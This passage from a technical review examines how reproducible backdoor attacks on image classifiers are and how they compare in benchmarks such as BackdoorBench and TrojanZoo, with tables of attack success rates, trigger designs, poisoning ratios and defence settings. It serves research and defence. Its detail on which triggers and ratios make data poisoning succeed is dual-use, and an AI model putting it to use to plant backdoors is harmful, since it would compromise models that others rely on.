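Longer training probably doesn't explain the difference, because it added little exposure to the trigger. The benchmark's network trained on poisoned images 25,000 times over 100 epochs, compared with 30,000 times over 200 epochs in the later study. At a 5% ratio, the benchmark's network trained on them 250,000 times, and the ASR was still only 88.74%. The choice of network also seems unimportant, since Tajalli and colleagues measured 100% on all three of their networks at 5%.

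Blended shows no comparable gap at these low ratios (94.8% at 0.3% in the later study and 93.30% at 0.5% in the benchmark), so whatever causes the gap mainly affects the small patch.

The published measurements suggest that the two groups used different patches. A white 3×3 square changes nothing on a white background, but on a black background it changes all 27 colour values by the maximum, an ℓ2 change of √27, or 5.2, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The size of the change should therefore vary widely between pictures. In the later study, however, the average ℓ2 change was 2.84 and the root mean square, calculated from the published mean squared error, was 2.85. These can be so close only if nearly every picture changed by a similar amount. For WaNet the two figures are 1.42 and 1.48, so the near-match does not come from the way the code computes the averages.

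A black-and-white patch, such as a checkerboard, would fit much better. With five white and four black pixels, it changes a corner of any uniform colour by 2.6 to 3.9. Such a patch is also easier to learn than a white square, because the network learns from clean photographs with a white corner that white there does not mean "airplane". If 2% of the 45,000 other training pictures had a white corner, the network would see 900 of these clean pictures and only 250 poisoned ones. With more poisoned images, it could still learn to link a white square to "airplane", but would lose some clean accuracy. This is a second possible reason, besides random crops, for the drop in clean accuracy that Wu and colleagues saw as they raised the ratio.

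The patch's pattern is inferred from averages, but it is easy to check because both groups released poisoned images. Two training runs at 0.5% would then show how much the pattern matters. One would use the benchmark's recipe with the later study's patch, and the other would use the later study's recipe with the white square. If one patch gives the high ASR under both recipes, the pattern explains the gap. If one recipe gives it with both patches, the cause is the crops, the learning rate or the code changes.

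### An order of checks

It makes sense to start with the checks that cost least and that later checks depend on.

1. Clean accuracy. Train the network once without an attack. BackdoorBench's main network reaches 93.65% on CIFAR-10. A shortfall of several points indicates a training fault, such as missing crops and flips. If only the backdoored model falls short, by about a tenth of its accuracy, the attacker may have poisoned the whole target class.
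2. Saved poisoned images. Subtract the clean original from several of them. A 3×3 patch should change at most nine pixels. Changes across the whole picture indicate lossy compression or an inverted mask, and no change at all means that the code never added the trigger.
3. Scoring rule. Run the clean model on the triggered test images. It should assign about 1% of them to the target class. A result near 10% on CIFAR-10 means that the real airplanes are still in the test set.
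4. Trigger. Compare the pattern, position and strength with the original, then train one model without crops and flips. A large rise in ASR means that they were damaging the trigger.
5. Poisoning ratio. Count the poisoned images in the saved data. If BadNets scores about 75% in a run meant to poison 5%, which is the benchmark's result at 1%, the code may have poisoned too few.
6. Schedule. Plot the learning rate, clean accuracy and ASR for every epoch. If the rate never falls, clean accuracy usually ends a few points low, and both scores may jump from one epoch to the next.
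7. Seeds. Repeat the run only after the other checks, since every repeat costs a full training run. A wide spread means that the published number may itself be an unusual draw.

Reading the ASR together with robust accuracy narrows the search further. In the CIFAR-10 values below, the fourth row comes from the benchmark's BadNets run with a one-pixel patch, and the other rows are what each fault should produce.

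| ASR | Robust accuracy | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| About 1% | About 93% | The network ignores the trigger |
| About 1% | Near 0%, most images in one other class | Training and scoring use different target classes |
| About 10% | About 93% | The attack failed and the score includes real airplanes |
| 64.61% | 33.90% | The network misses the trigger on about a third of images |
| Low | Low, errors spread over many classes | The test code damages the images, for example by normalising them twice |

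Tajalli and colleagues published the average ℓ2 change that each attack makes on CIFAR-10, again with pixel values from 0 to 1. Other testers can use these averages as reference values for the trigger check.

| Attack | Training trigger | Test trigger |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2.84 | Same |
| Blended | 4.92 | Same |
| WaNet | 1.42 | Same |
| BppAttack | 0.53 | Same |
| Adap-Patch | 2.06 | 6.77 |
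| Adap-Blend | 2.63 | 4.97 |
| Narcissus | 3.43 | 9.98 |

A WaNet rebuild with its offsets in the wrong units would give a value far above the published 1.42. The comparison takes minutes and needs no trained network. However, a matching value doesn't confirm that the pattern is correct, because quite different patches can have similar averages.

### Where documentation misleads

The benchmark's 2022 settings list gives 100 epochs for CIFAR-10 but puts WaNet's learning-rate drops at epochs 100, 200, 300 and 400. The first drop would come only as a 100-epoch run ends, so either WaNet trained for longer than listed or its learning rate never fell.

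BackdoorBench's documentation does not fully specify the settings for a WaNet run. According to the README, settings come from configuration files and the command line. The reference page for the WaNet code, *attack.Wanet*, also describes a second configuration file for the attack's own defaults, but it does not give the number of epochs. A user should print the combined settings at the start of the run and log the learning rate.

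The Input-aware attack's classifier has the same four learning-rate drop points, so its results are a weak clue. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.9% to 91.0%, about three points below the clean model's. A learning rate that never dropped could cause this loss, but so could the attack itself.

The benchmark's default cross ratio is 2, so it cannot be a share of the batch, although the WaNet page describes it as the ratio of cover samples in a batch. The page gives the warp's strength as a whole number, although the original value is 0.5. It also has separate settings for random crops and rotations, so a tester should check whether WaNet and BadNets train with the same augmentation.

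The BadNets training command takes the path to an image file, which it uses as the trigger. The README shows how to generate a white square at that path, but the attack will use whatever picture is in the file, so one left over from another experiment would change the attack without causing an error. The example's output folder, "badnet_0_1", could lead to a similar mistake, because the name suggests a 10% ratio but does not set one.

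Results can also come from different versions of the benchmark. The 2022 version used VGG-19 without batch normalisation, while the extended version used VGG19-BN. This switch changed both the values and which results exist. Wu and colleagues left the defences ANP and DBD out of the 2022 VGG-19 results. ANP removes neurons that react strongly to small changes in their weights, and its developers had written in a repository issue that it does not suit networks without batch normalisation. DBD, which separates feature learning from label learning, was unstable on VGG-19 but stable on VGG19-BN.

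For the extended version, Wu and colleagues rewrote the data processing and reorganised the code into classes. The repository keeps both versions, so anyone comparing results should say which one they used. The paper reports 20 attacks, while the README lists 16 and omits Adap-Blend. The paper's dataset table lists CIFAR-100 images as 64×64, but the originals are 32×32. If the table is right and the code enlarges the images, a 3×3 patch added afterwards would cover a quarter of its usual share of the image.

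An older BackdoorBench documentation page uses different names for the BadNets script and its configuration file than newer code does. Running its commands with newer code will usually produce an error, which is less dangerous than a changed default that lets the code run without one.

### What other groups found when they reran the attacks

Tajalli and colleagues confirmed that WaNet can work very well on CIFAR-10, although its success varied widely between seeds. They also found a drop in clean accuracy, which the ASR does not measure. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy fell from 73.3% without an attack to 66.8% with WaNet at a 5% ratio. It was 66.6% at a 0.3% ratio, so the number of poisoned images can hardly be the reason. WaNet's training procedure is a more likely cause, perhaps including the random rotations. Running that procedure without any poisoned images or cover samples would test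 this.

With the default mask density, the benchmark's version of the Input-aware attack reached an ASR of 89.22% on CIFAR-10, compared with the 99.32% that Nguyen and Tran reported. The benchmark's apparently shorter training may explain much of the gap. The network also matters, because the same settings gave 96.77% on VGG-19.

SSBA lacks a clear independent test on CIFAR-10. In the 2022 BackdoorBench benchmark, its attack success rate (ASR) was 1.62% at a 0.1% poisoning ratio and 35.67% at 0.5%. These low scores do not contradict the original paper, which used larger images and a 10% ratio. The benchmark is also not fully independent, because its leader, Baoyuan Wu, co-wrote the SSBA paper. Wu and colleagues found that many strings other than the one used in training could also activate the backdoor. A rebuild that hides the wrong string at test time might therefore still score well, so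 a high ASR does not confirm that the encoding is right.

The Narcissus port by Tajalli and colleagues only partly supports the attack's main claim, which is that 25 images are enough on CIFAR-10. The port used at least 150, so its high ASR shows that the port works but not that 25 images are enough. It also reached 100% ASR on VGG16 and ViT-Small with 2,500 images.

### What to release

Most of the defence papers that Abad and colleagues surveyed come with code, but code alone would not resolve the BadNets mismatch. Readers would also need the trigger file and the settings of the actual run. A release that lets others find the cause of a mismatch contains the following:

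| Release | What others can check |
|---|---|
| Exact code version, including local fixes | Whether they are running the same program |
| Combined settings after all defaults and overrides | Epochs, learning rate, target class, order of processing steps |
| Trigger file, or the weights of the trigger generator | Pattern and strength in training and testing |
| Indices of poisoned images and cover samples | Ratio, denominator and choice of images |
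| Final checkpoint and test predictions | Scores, without retraining |
| Seeds and a log of every epoch | Schedule, stability and failed runs |
| Package versions exported from the working environment | Differences between software libraries |

BackdoorBench's downloads include the poisoned training and test images and the trained model, plus the cover-sample test set for attacks such as WaNet. The README does not list run settings or package versions. Tajalli and colleagues save the attack settings, but they provide no models or poisoned data for Tiny ImageNet, one of their four datasets, so anyone who wants to inspect a model for it has to retrain one.

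Even a thorough release may not reproduce every printed number. Tajalli and colleagues measured how far poisoned and clean images separate inside the network, but they calculated some of these values before fixing the random seed for that step. Their released code uses a fixed seed, and they warn that its values are not directly comparable with the ones in their main tables. Such a warning keeps other groups from looking for a fault in their own rebuild.

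Package lists are more reliable when software exports them. The older BackdoorBench page lists both PyTorch 1.11 and 1.10.0, but a user cannot install both in one environment. Before publishing, a group can catch such errors by asking someone who did not run the experiment to install the release on a different machine, score the saved model and retrain one attack.

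## Comparing attacks under one protocol

Once a tester has rebuilt several attacks and can explain any gaps from the published numbers, the attacks can be compared with each other. A ranking by attack success rate (ASR) is fair only if every attack ran under the same conditions. Five conditions matter most, though no protocol can hold all of them equal at once: what the attacker controls, how many images the attacker poisons, how visible the trigger is, the training recipe, and the effort spent tuning each attack.

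### Conditions that conflict

WaNet and the Input-aware attack work partly by altering the training. Training every network with the same recipe removes that part of their method. If they keep their own training, they may beat BadNets because they control the training, not because their triggers are better. Attacks also differ in which images they can poison. Clean-label attacks can poison only images from the target class, so on Tiny ImageNet, which has 500 training images per class, using an equal number of poisoned images limits every attack to 500.

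Visible change is hard to equalise because different measures disagree. Tajalli and colleagues found that BadNets had a smaller average ℓ2 change than Blended on CIFAR-10 (2.84 against 4.92), but a much larger average maximum change to a single pixel value (0.811 against 0.191, on a scale from 0 to 1). Blended's changes grow in proportion to its opacity, so if that was the usual 0.2, a tester could match BadNets in two ways:

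$$\alpha_{\ell_2} = 0.2 \times \frac{2.84}{4.92} \approx 0.12 \qquad \alpha_{\max} = 0.2 \times \frac{0.811}{0.191} \approx 0.85$$

At 0.12 the overlay is faint, and at 0.85 the cartoon almost replaces the photograph. Both versions are "equally visible" by a standard measure.

Tuning effort raises a similar problem. Ten trial runs are enough to explore one setting thoroughly, but trying every combination of two values for five settings takes 32 runs.

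A tester therefore has to decide what the comparison is for, and let the other conditions differ openly.

| Question | Hold equal | Allow to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Which trigger does a network learn more easily? | Access, number of poisoned images, recipe, a stated limit on visible change | Trigger pattern |
| How much does control over training add? | Trigger, number of poisoned images, visible change | Training procedure |
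| What could an outsider who supplies data achieve? | Access, number of supplied images | Everything the outsider can choose |

### Poisoning attacks under changed conditions

Schwarzschild and colleagues rebuilt two clean-label backdoors, the label-consistent attack and the hidden-trigger attack. They also rebuilt two attacks without a trigger, feature collision and convex polytope, which are designed to make a network misclassify one particular test picture. They first approximated each original set-up, then changed one part of it. Each experiment normally had 100 trials with randomly chosen classes and images. The score is the share of trials that succeeded.

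| Change to the original set-up | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Label-consistent | Hidden-trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| SGD training with normalisation, crops and flips | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim's network | 4% | 88% | 80% | 18% |
| Pixel changes of at most 8 levels | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Pretraining on CIFAR-100, then training on CIFAR-10 | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
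| Attacker does not know the victim's network | 4% | 16% | 86% | 2% |

Two entries repeat the first row because the original set-ups already met the condition. Convex polytope used a ResNet-18, and the label-consistent attacker did not know the victim's network. The main text gives 19.09% instead of 12% for convex polytope with SGD and augmentation. The hidden-trigger baseline is also unclear, since one passage gives its limit as 16 levels and another as 8. If it was 8, the drop from 69% to 59% is only variation between two sets of trials.

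The ranking changes from row to row. Feature collision is the best attack in the first row and the worst in the fourth. Patch size and pattern also affected success. The hidden-trigger attack, which usually uses an 8×8 patch, scored 20% with a 3×3 patch and 33% with a 5×5 patch. When the label-consistent attack used the hidden-trigger attack's patch, its success fell from 86% to 2%.

Poisoning the same percentage of the data did not make the comparison fair either. In another test, the attacker always poisoned 1% of the data, while the training set grew from 500 to 50,000 images. Each attack kept its original set-up.

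| Poisoned / training images | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Label-consistent | Hidden-trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 500 | 46% | 100% | 6% | 26% |
| 50 / 5,000 | 63% | 88% | 10% | 50% |
| 500 / 50,000 | 78% | 26% | 92% | 53% |

Convex polytope fell from first to last, swapping places with the label-consistent attack. When Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated the test with one shared set-up, no attack exceeded 33% and they found no consistent trend. A percentage alone is therefore a poor measure of how hard the attacker's task is.

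The final benchmark in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* limits every pixel change in the training images to 8 intensity levels and lets backdoor attacks use any 5×5 patch as the trigger. For CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch, the attacker may poison 500 images. In 300 trials, 100 on each of three networks, the label-consistent attack succeeded 3 times (1.0%) and the hidden-trigger attack 8 times (2.7%), too few successes to say which is better. Witches' Brew, a newer attack without a trigger, succeeded in 26% of trials.

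BackdoorBench's version of the label-consistent attack, also with 500 poisoned images, reached an ASR of 90.6%. The limit on visible change probably explains much of the gap. Schwarzschild and colleagues apply it to the whole poisoned image, including the patch, so the network trains on an almost invisible patch. BackdoorBench's cap of 8 most likely covers only the adversarial changes and leaves the patch fully visible. A single 5×5 patch also rules out the four-corner pattern that Turner and colleagues designed to survive crops and flips.

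Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that impressive results in this field are largely artefacts of inconsistent experiments. Their evidence supports this for the four attacks they examined in detail, but the two backdoor attacks among them are both clean-label. BadNets, which changes labels, still had an attack success rate of 74.73% with 500 poisoned images in BackdoorBench.

### TrojanZoo's shared triggers

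*TrojanZoo* deals with visible change by defining every attack's trigger by a mask, a transparency and a pattern. Its 2022 version contains 8 attacks and 14 defences. Pang and colleagues set the same trigger size and transparency for every attack and adjusted the number of optimisation steps so that no attack lowered clean accuracy by more than 3%. They made ten backdoored models per setting and tested each on 100 triggered pictures.

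Attackers in *TrojanZoo* are in a similar position, since each one supplies a finished model that a victim builds on. Even BadNets retrains a clean model there. Their access is not fully equal, because ESB adds a trigger-recognising module to the network.

The table compares BadNets and TrojanNN with two stronger attacks. Latent Backdoor ties the trigger to the network's internal representation of the target class, so that the backdoor survives further training. IMC optimises the trigger and the model together. In the last column, the attacker plants the backdoor using ImageNet images, and the victim then uses the model for CIFAR-10. All tasks have ten classes.

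| Attack | CIFAR-10, 3×3, 20% opacity | CIFAR-10, 3×3, opaque | ImageNet subset, 7×7, 20% opacity | ImageNet subset to CIFAR-10, 3×3, opaque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 72.4% | 94.5% | 11.4% | 77.0% |
| TrojanNN | 91.5% | 100% | 11.6% | 26.9% |
| Latent Backdoor | 100% | 100% | 11.4% | 10.0% |
| IMC | 100% | 100% | 96.6% | 14.3% |

IMC leads BadNets by 27.6 points with the faint trigger but by only 5.5 with the opaque one. A faint patch favours attacks that can compute their own pattern over those that must use a given one, as BadNets does. ESB depends on opacity even more, scoring 10.3% on CIFAR-10 with the faint patch and 100% on the ImageNet subset with an opaque one.

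The ranking of the attacks almost reverses when the victim's task changes. BadNets kept an ASR of 77.0%, while Latent Backdoor and IMC fell close to the level of a failed attack. Pang and colleagues suggest that the stronger attacks fit the original training data too closely. The best attack therefore depends on whether the victim will use the model for the same task, and the usual CIFAR-10 comparison does not test a change of task.

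### BackdoorBench's frozen settings

The 2022 BackdoorBench reports 8,000 evaluations of attack-defence pairs, the product of 8 attacks, 10 defence conditions (nine defences and none), 5 poisoning ratios, 4 datasets and 5 networks. When the target is class 0, the two clean-label attacks are impossible in 8 of the 20 combinations of dataset and ratio, which rules out 800 evaluations.

The extended version reports 11,492 pairs, about a fifth of the 52,800 possible with 20 attacks and 32 defences on four datasets, four networks and five ratios. Anyone who averages an attack's results over this collection should first check that the other attacks ran under the same conditions.

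Wu and colleagues use the settings that a method's original paper recommends or, if it recommends none, search for settings that reproduce its published results. They then keep these settings for every other dataset, network and poisoning ratio. They point out that tuning each method separately takes effort and that the best settings may change with the dataset, the network and the opposing method. Even after a full search, a user would have no rule for choosing the settings, so Wu and colleagues count sensitivity to settings as part of a method's performance.

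This argument is sound for someone who has to run a method without much guidance, but it is weaker for estimating a threat, because an attacker can run many trials privately and use only the best one.

Freezing each attack's settings at its designers' recommended values also favours attacks already tuned for the benchmark's set-up. Nguyen and Tran developed WaNet and the Input-aware attack partly on CIFAR-10, so their recommended values suit small images. The original experiments for BadNets, Blended and SSBA did not use CIFAR-10. Newer attacks whose designers used BackdoorBench's code and recipe benefit even more.

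Searching for missing values also makes the comparison unequal. When an attack has no recommended values, the search aims to match its published score, so an inflated score in the original paper can lead to a stronger version of the attack in the benchmark.

The effect of freezing an attack's settings depends on the attack. At a 10% ratio, enlarging the BadNets patch from 3×3 to 5×5 raised the ASR by less than 3 points, so retuning would hardly change its rank at that ratio. For the label-consistent attack, Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the success rate fell from 86% to 10% when they tightened the limit on pixel changes from 16 levels to 8. Their set-up also limited the patch, so the effect in BackdoorBench may be smaller, but a frozen value can determine whether an attack works.

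### How new attacks treat their baselines

*Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced an attack for datasets in which some classes have many training images and others few. The paper compared it with the label-consistent attack, SIG, WaNet and the Input-aware attack, using the first version of BackdoorBench's code.

Pang, Sun and colleagues adjusted some of the older attacks. For SIG, they used an amplitude of 20 and poisoned half of the target class on the long-tailed CIFAR-10, then raised these to 40 and 80% on the long-tailed CIFAR-100 so that the attack would succeed. They also changed the label-consistent attack between datasets, but kept the original poisoning and cover-sample shares for WaNet and the Input-aware attack. They report sweeps over four settings of their own attack, including trigger strength, but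 their supplement contains no such sweeps for the baselines.

The first two rows below are corrected for unequal class sizes, and the last two are not. Each figure is an average over several target classes.

| Dataset and network | New attack | Best older attack | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-tailed CIFAR-10 | 96.24% | WaNet, 95.74% | 0.5 points |
| Long-tailed CIFAR-100 | 98.49% | Input-aware, 97.93% | 0.6 points |
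| Long-tailed CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 98.57% | Input-aware, 96.08% | 2.5 points |
| Long-tailed ImageNet subset | 98.64% | Input-aware, 96.67% | 2.0 points |

On CIFAR-10, the new attack leads WaNet by half a point, which is less than the effect of changing one setting. Raising the new attack's trigger strength from 0.1 to 0.15 increased its ASR from 97.26% to 98.89% for one target class. That sweep did not correct for class sizes, so the figures are not directly comparable, but trying a few different settings for WaNet could plausibly close the gap.

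WaNet averaged only 26.81% on the ImageNet subset, which Pang, Sun and colleagues attribute to the complexity of the data. Tajalli and colleagues measured 97.2% for WaNet at a 5% ratio on Imagenette, which also has ten ImageNet classes, although their version is not long-tailed. The low score may therefore be due as much to the settings or the class sizes as to WaNet itself.

The large leads over the clean-label attacks have another cause, which is that those attacks poison far fewer pictures. When the target was one of the small classes in CIFAR-10, the label-consistent attack reached 31.17% and the new attack 96.28%. Poisoning half of a small class changes only a few pictures, whereas WaNet and the Input-aware attack poison a tenth of the whole training set. The gap therefore reflects access to the training data, so it can't show which trigger is better designed. Pang, Sun and colleagues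 were more careful with Lotus, an attack whose trigger works only on certain subsets of a class, and left it out because its success rate would not be comparable.

*SPD* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that uses one backdoor to hide another from detectors. Its supplement lists the attack's settings for each dataset. A parameter controlling the trigger's visibility is set to 5 on CIFAR-10 and 20 on GTSRB, and the patch for the first backdoor grows from 2 pixels to 8 on larger images. The supplement also includes results for nine older attacks but omits their trigger strengths and poisoning ratios, so readers cannot tell from it whether those attacks were also adjusted for each dataset.

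In one test, Yuan and colleagues set the target for each class to the next class on the list. SPD came first on CIFAR-10 with an ASR of 95.20%, ahead of FTrojan at 92.72%. On GTSRB, SPD came third with 98.28%, behind FTrojan at 99.02% and SIG at 98.85%. The SIG result cannot come from the original clean-label attack, because with correct labels the network would learn that a striped frog is still a frog, not that it belongs to the next class. Yuan and colleagues must have combined SIG's stripes with false labels, which makes the attackers' access more equal but produces a different attack under the same name.

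### Equal tuning effort

A fairer comparison gives every attack, old or new, the same opportunity for tuning:

1. Fix the access, the number of poisoned images and a limit on visible change.
2. Give each attack the same number of trial runs, for example ten, with settings drawn at random from a range published in advance.
3. Choose the settings with the highest ASR on validation images, and reject any that cost more than an agreed amount of clean accuracy.
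4. Retrain with new seeds, and score these runs on the test images.
5. Report the default score, the tuned score and the median of the ten trials.

The median addresses Wu and colleagues' concern about sensitivity to settings. An attack with a tuned score of 99% and a median of 95% works with almost any sensible settings. If the median is 30%, the attacker needs skill or patience to find settings that work.

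Tuning each attack separately for every configuration takes far more computing than using frozen settings. BackdoorBench's 8,000 evaluations use 800 models trained before any defence is applied. Ten tuning trials and five final runs for each of those models would require 12,000 training runs. Tuning once on CIFAR-10 and freezing the result would add only 80 trial runs for eight attacks at one poisoning ratio and on one network, but it would again favour attacks that suit CIFAR-10. Tuning on two quite different datasets and testing on a third is a reasonable compromise.

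Giving each attack the same number of trials also doesn't perfectly equalize effort, because the Input-aware attack has more settings than BadNets and takes longer to train. Equal computing time would instead give the faster attack more trials. A graph of each attack's best score after one, two, five and ten trials lets readers compare the attacks at different levels of effort.

### A reversal of rank

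In BackdoorBench, Blended reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 93.30% on CIFAR-10 at a 0.5% poisoning ratio, while BadNets reached 50.06%. Tajalli and colleagues found the opposite order at a 0.3% ratio, with an ASR of 100% for BadNets and 94.8% for Blended.

The reversal probably occurred because the two groups seem to have used different patches for BadNets. The later results come from single runs, but chance is an unlikely explanation because BadNets was also ahead by 10 to 13 points at 0.3% on CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and Imagenette.

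Each study compares one patch with one overlay under one recipe, so neither shows that BadNets or Blended is the stronger attack in general. Comparing patches with overlays as types of trigger requires several of each, such as a white square, a checkerboard and a coloured square against three different overlay pictures. If the patches' attack success rates range from 50% to 100% while the overlays all reach about 94%, the specific pattern affects success more than the type of trigger does.

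### Why Tajalli and colleagues publish no single ranking

Tajalli and colleagues used one training recipe for ten attacks but decline to rank them by strength or stealth. Five of the attacks only poison data, four also control training, and DFBA edits a finished model. The attacks also have different goals and poisoning limits. An attacker with more control can remove one kind of evidence while leaving another. An attack that gives the attacker less control may look stealthy only because it failed.

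Their results include a clear example of the latter. On Imagenette, BppAttack's triggered and clean pictures were hard to tell apart inside the network at a 0.3% ratio, where the distance between them was 0.04, compared with 1.34 at 5%. But the ASR at 0.3% was about 1%, so the attack had barely created a backdoor.

Even among working attacks, the ranking by size of trace depends on where a defender looks. Tajalli and colleagues measured the traces each attack leaves in the images, in the network's internal representations and in its weights. The table gives each attack's average rank among all tested configurations, from 0 for the smallest trace to 1 for the largest.

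| Attack | Attacker controls | Pictures | Representations | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Data | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blended | Data | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| BppAttack | Training | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Adap-Patch | Data | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Narcissus | Data | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Grond | Training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| DFBA | Finished model | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

BppAttack leaves the smallest trace in the pictures, Adap-Patch in the representations, and Grond, a clean-label attack that also controls training, in the model weights. Combining the three columns into a single score would require deciding how much each column counts, and that decision can change the order. If they count equally, Adap-Patch averages 0.44 and BppAttack 0.51, so Adap-Patch looks stealthier. If the pictures count for half of the score, BppAttack averages 0.42 and Adap-Patch 0.47.

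Tajalli and colleagues name Grond as the most balanced attack because its worst position is better than that of any other attack. Two of them, Xu and Picek, helped develop Grond, which is specifically designed to leave small traces in the weights. This is a good reason for another group to repeat the measurement with the same tuning effort for every attack, though it does not make the measurement wrong.

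## Testing defences against the rebuilt attacks

A defence tries to remove a backdoor, or prevent one from forming, without harming the model's ordinary accuracy. How well it appears to work depends heavily on the attack's settings. In the 2022 BackdoorBench, one of the defences below was the least effective of four against the label-consistent attack at a 5% poisoning ratio and the most effective at 10%.

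### Four defences

Fine-tuning trains the finished model further on a small set of clean images, which can weaken the link between the trigger and the target class. Wu and colleagues used 5% of the training set, or 2,500 images on CIFAR-10, for fine-tuning and for two of the other defences.

Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger-like pattern for each class. If the pattern for one class is very small, the defence flags the model and uses that pattern to repair it. Otherwise, it leaves the model unchanged.

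Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) removes the neurons most sensitive to small changes in their weights, because neurons involved in a backdoor tend to be unusually sensitive.

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) starts from the suspect training data and needs no clean images. It relies on networks learning poisoned images faster than clean ones. BackdoorBench's version trains for 20 epochs and isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss. It then trains for 60 epochs on the rest, and spends 20 more raising the loss on the isolated images to make the network unlearn the trigger.

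### More poison can be easier to remove

The table shows the ASR of the label-consistent attack on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18.

| Poisoning ratio | No defence | Fine-tuning | Neural Cleanse | ANP | ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 18.61% | 10.82% | 4.06% | 6.60% | 11.68% |
| 1% | 90.63% | 87.16% | 3.67% | 10.61% | 11.79% |
| 5% | 99.50% | 96.34% | 3.58% | 5.06% | 99.37% |
| 10% | 99.92% | 11.34% | 6.99% | 4.81% | 0.00% |

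Wu and colleagues traced ABL's reversal to the 500 images it isolates. At a 5% poisoning ratio, none of the 500 were poisoned, so the final stage unlearned clean images and left the backdoor in place. A random draw would have contained about 25 poisoned images. The network must therefore have learned the poisoned images more slowly than many clean ones, whereas ABL relies on it learning them faster. This is likely because the attack's adversarial changes make the images harder to recognise. At 10%, all 500 were poisoned, probably because every training airplane then carries the trigger and the network can rely on the trigger alone.

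Fine-tuning shows a similar rise and fall. Before fine-tuning, the model attacked at 5% already classified 99% of the defender's clean images correctly, compared with only 92% for the model attacked at 10%. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model that already fits these images changes little when trained on them again. Most of the 8% that the other model misclassified are probably airplanes, and relearning that class could easily displace the trigger.

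That cannot be the whole explanation, because all eight attacks in the benchmark had a lower ASR after fine-tuning at a 10% poisoning ratio than at 5%, including those that spread the poison over every class. ASR fell from 89.34% to 1.72% for the Input-aware attack, but only from 98.78% to 96.11% for Blended. Running the label-consistent attack at 8%, which leaves 1,000 ordinary airplanes in the training set, would show how much of its drop comes from having no ordinary airplanes left at 10%.

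ANP also tends to prune more neurons at higher ratios. Wu and colleagues give the example of SIG, where ANP pruned 328 neurons at 5% and 466 at 10%. The extra pruning made little difference, since the ASR was already down to 0.21% at 5%. The ratio mattered more for Blended, whose ASR after ANP was 53.54% at 0.5%, 37.01% at 1%, 11.98% at 5% and 2.19% at 10%.

ABL has a built-in problem at low poisoning ratios. At 0.5%, CIFAR-10 contains only 250 poisoned images, so at least half of the 500 images that ABL isolates must be clean. With BadNets at this ratio, the ASR was 50.06% without a defence and 71.78% with ABL. These figures come from separate training runs because ABL trains its own network, so the increase does not necessarily mean that unlearning strengthened the backdoor. At 5% and 10%, ABL reduced the ASR of BadNets to zero.

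Some of these results also varied when Wu and colleagues repeated them with five seeds. ABL's results fluctuated widely at low ratios because the share of poisoned images among those it isolated was unstable. Neural Cleanse's results also varied a lot because its search sometimes flagged the model and sometimes missed it, so the share of models it flags is more informative than its average ASR.

### The defence's own settings

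ANP needs a threshold that determines how many neurons it removes. The table shows the threshold's effect on a BadNets model with a 3×3 patch, on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18.

| ANP threshold | Clean accuracy | ASR | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.32% | 95.03% | 4.67% |
| 0.2 | 86.93% | 8.09% | 83.27% |
| 0.3 | 87.46% | 2.87% | 85.68% |
| 0.4 | 85.37% | 1.20% | 84.69% |
| 0.5 | 80.17% | 0.43% | 81.80% |
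| 0.6 | 70.27% | 0.07% | 74.50% |

Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.6 cuts the ASR from 8.09% to 0.07% but also cuts clean accuracy from 86.93% to 70.27%. A threshold of 0.6 is the best setting by ASR alone, but the last step lowers the ASR by about a third of a point and clean accuracy by ten points. The best threshold also depends on the attack. Against the Input-aware attack at its default mask density, the same increase from 0.2 to 0.6 raised the ASR from 2.40% to 8.61%.

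The benchmark's documentation is inconsistent about which threshold it used. The 2022 paper gives a fixed value of 0.2, while its supplement describes a rule that allows pruning to reduce the model's clean accuracy by up to 10%. In the main results, ANP left this BadNets model with a clean accuracy of 84.17% and an ASR of 0.73%. These results fall between the rows for 0.4 and 0.5, which fits the 10% rule, so anyone rerunning the defence at 0.2 should expect an ASR closer to 8%.

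ABL has a flooding value, a floor that stops the training loss from falling too far in the first stage. With the 3×3 patch, changing this value hardly mattered. At all five values from 0.1 to 1.7, the ASR was at most 0.01% on PreAct-ResNet18 and at least 90% on VGG-19. In the extended benchmark, Wu and colleagues also found that ABL's setting had little influence, but they tested it only against BadNets and Blended at a 5% ratio. The value mattered much more with the 1×1 patch on PreAct-ResNet18, where 0.9 left an ASR of 0.03% and 1.3 destroyed the model.

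Settings can also fail on a different network. Fine-tuning a backdoored vision transformer with the benchmark's usual settings cut the ASR of BadNets from 94.11% to 8.81%, but it also cut clean accuracy from 94.58% to 42.00%. Wu and colleagues conclude that defences designed for convolutional networks may not suit transformers. The drop in accuracy could also be due to a learning rate that is too high for a pretrained transformer, and a short sweep of lower rates would test this.

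### Scoring a defence

The extended BackdoorBench combines the change in ASR and the change in clean accuracy into a defence effectiveness rate (DER), which it takes from earlier work on a fine-tuning defence:

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\text{ASR}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{clean}}) + 1}{2}$$

Here Δ is the value before the defence minus the value after it, with percentages written as fractions. A perfect defence against a perfect attack scores 1, and a defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. In the ANP table, thresholds of 0.3 and 0.4 both score 0.94, compared with 0.91 for 0.2 and 0.87 for 0.6.

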